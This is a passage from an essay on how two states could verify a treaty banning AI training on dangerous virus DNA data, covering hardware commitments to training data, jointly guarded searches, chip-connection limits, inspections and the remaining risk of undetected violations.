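| Each state receives one yes or no for each large training run on the other side | Trade secrets and privacy |
| Both states inspect the search program, which accepts only DNA strings above an agreed length | Trade secrets |
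| The search runs in a jointly guarded data centre on the host's territory, and only the verdict leaves | Espionage and privacy |
| Inspectors may count chips and check the connections between them, but may not see code or data | Trade secrets and espionage |
| Developers train the models covered by the treaty away from military sites | Espionage |
| Each side gets the same number of visits, may reject individual inspectors, and may use managed access | Espionage |
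| The treaty authorises the search under both countries' data laws and keeps its records out of copyright lawsuits | Privacy and copyright |

Harack explains how the search could work. The developer's hardware makes commitments to the data during training, in a way the other state can trust. Later, in the jointly guarded data centre, a program uses these commitments to confirm that the developer has supplied the same data, then searches it. The developer never sees the list of forbidden sequences, which makes it harder to disguise the sequences the program will look for.

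Much of this equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The faster version of Training Witnesses has a similar weakness because it assumes that the developer can't tamper with a program running inside the developer's own system. That assumption is unsafe if an intelligence service is helping the developer, though it may hold for a university laboratory.

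Physical inspections could fill some of the gaps in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections out of each small group of chips (for example, 128). The group could still run a finished model and send text to users, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the data centre and monitor the connections, but would not have to see any code. If the two states limited most of their chips this way, they would have far fewer machines to check for training.

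Yet a state could accept all these terms and still break the ban. A group of 128 chips might be enough to retrain a finished model on a small collection of virus data. A government could do this in a military laboratory, where employees would have good reason to fear reporting it. The assurance is worth $dV$, so if $d$, the chance of preventing such a violation, is low, the treaty could be not worth accepting even after safeguards had removed most of its drawbacks. Demanding access to every military laboratory would raise $d$, but it would also bring back the espionage risk that the terms are meant to reduce.

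The treaty would make more sense if each state mainly feared what its rival's largest models could learn from virus data. The treaty could then ban only training runs of the size that Baker and colleagues consider practical to verify from using that data. Even in those runs, inspectors could miss a small amount of forbidden data that a developer added without recording. The two governments would have to decide whether to accept a ban under which they could probably catch only large violations.
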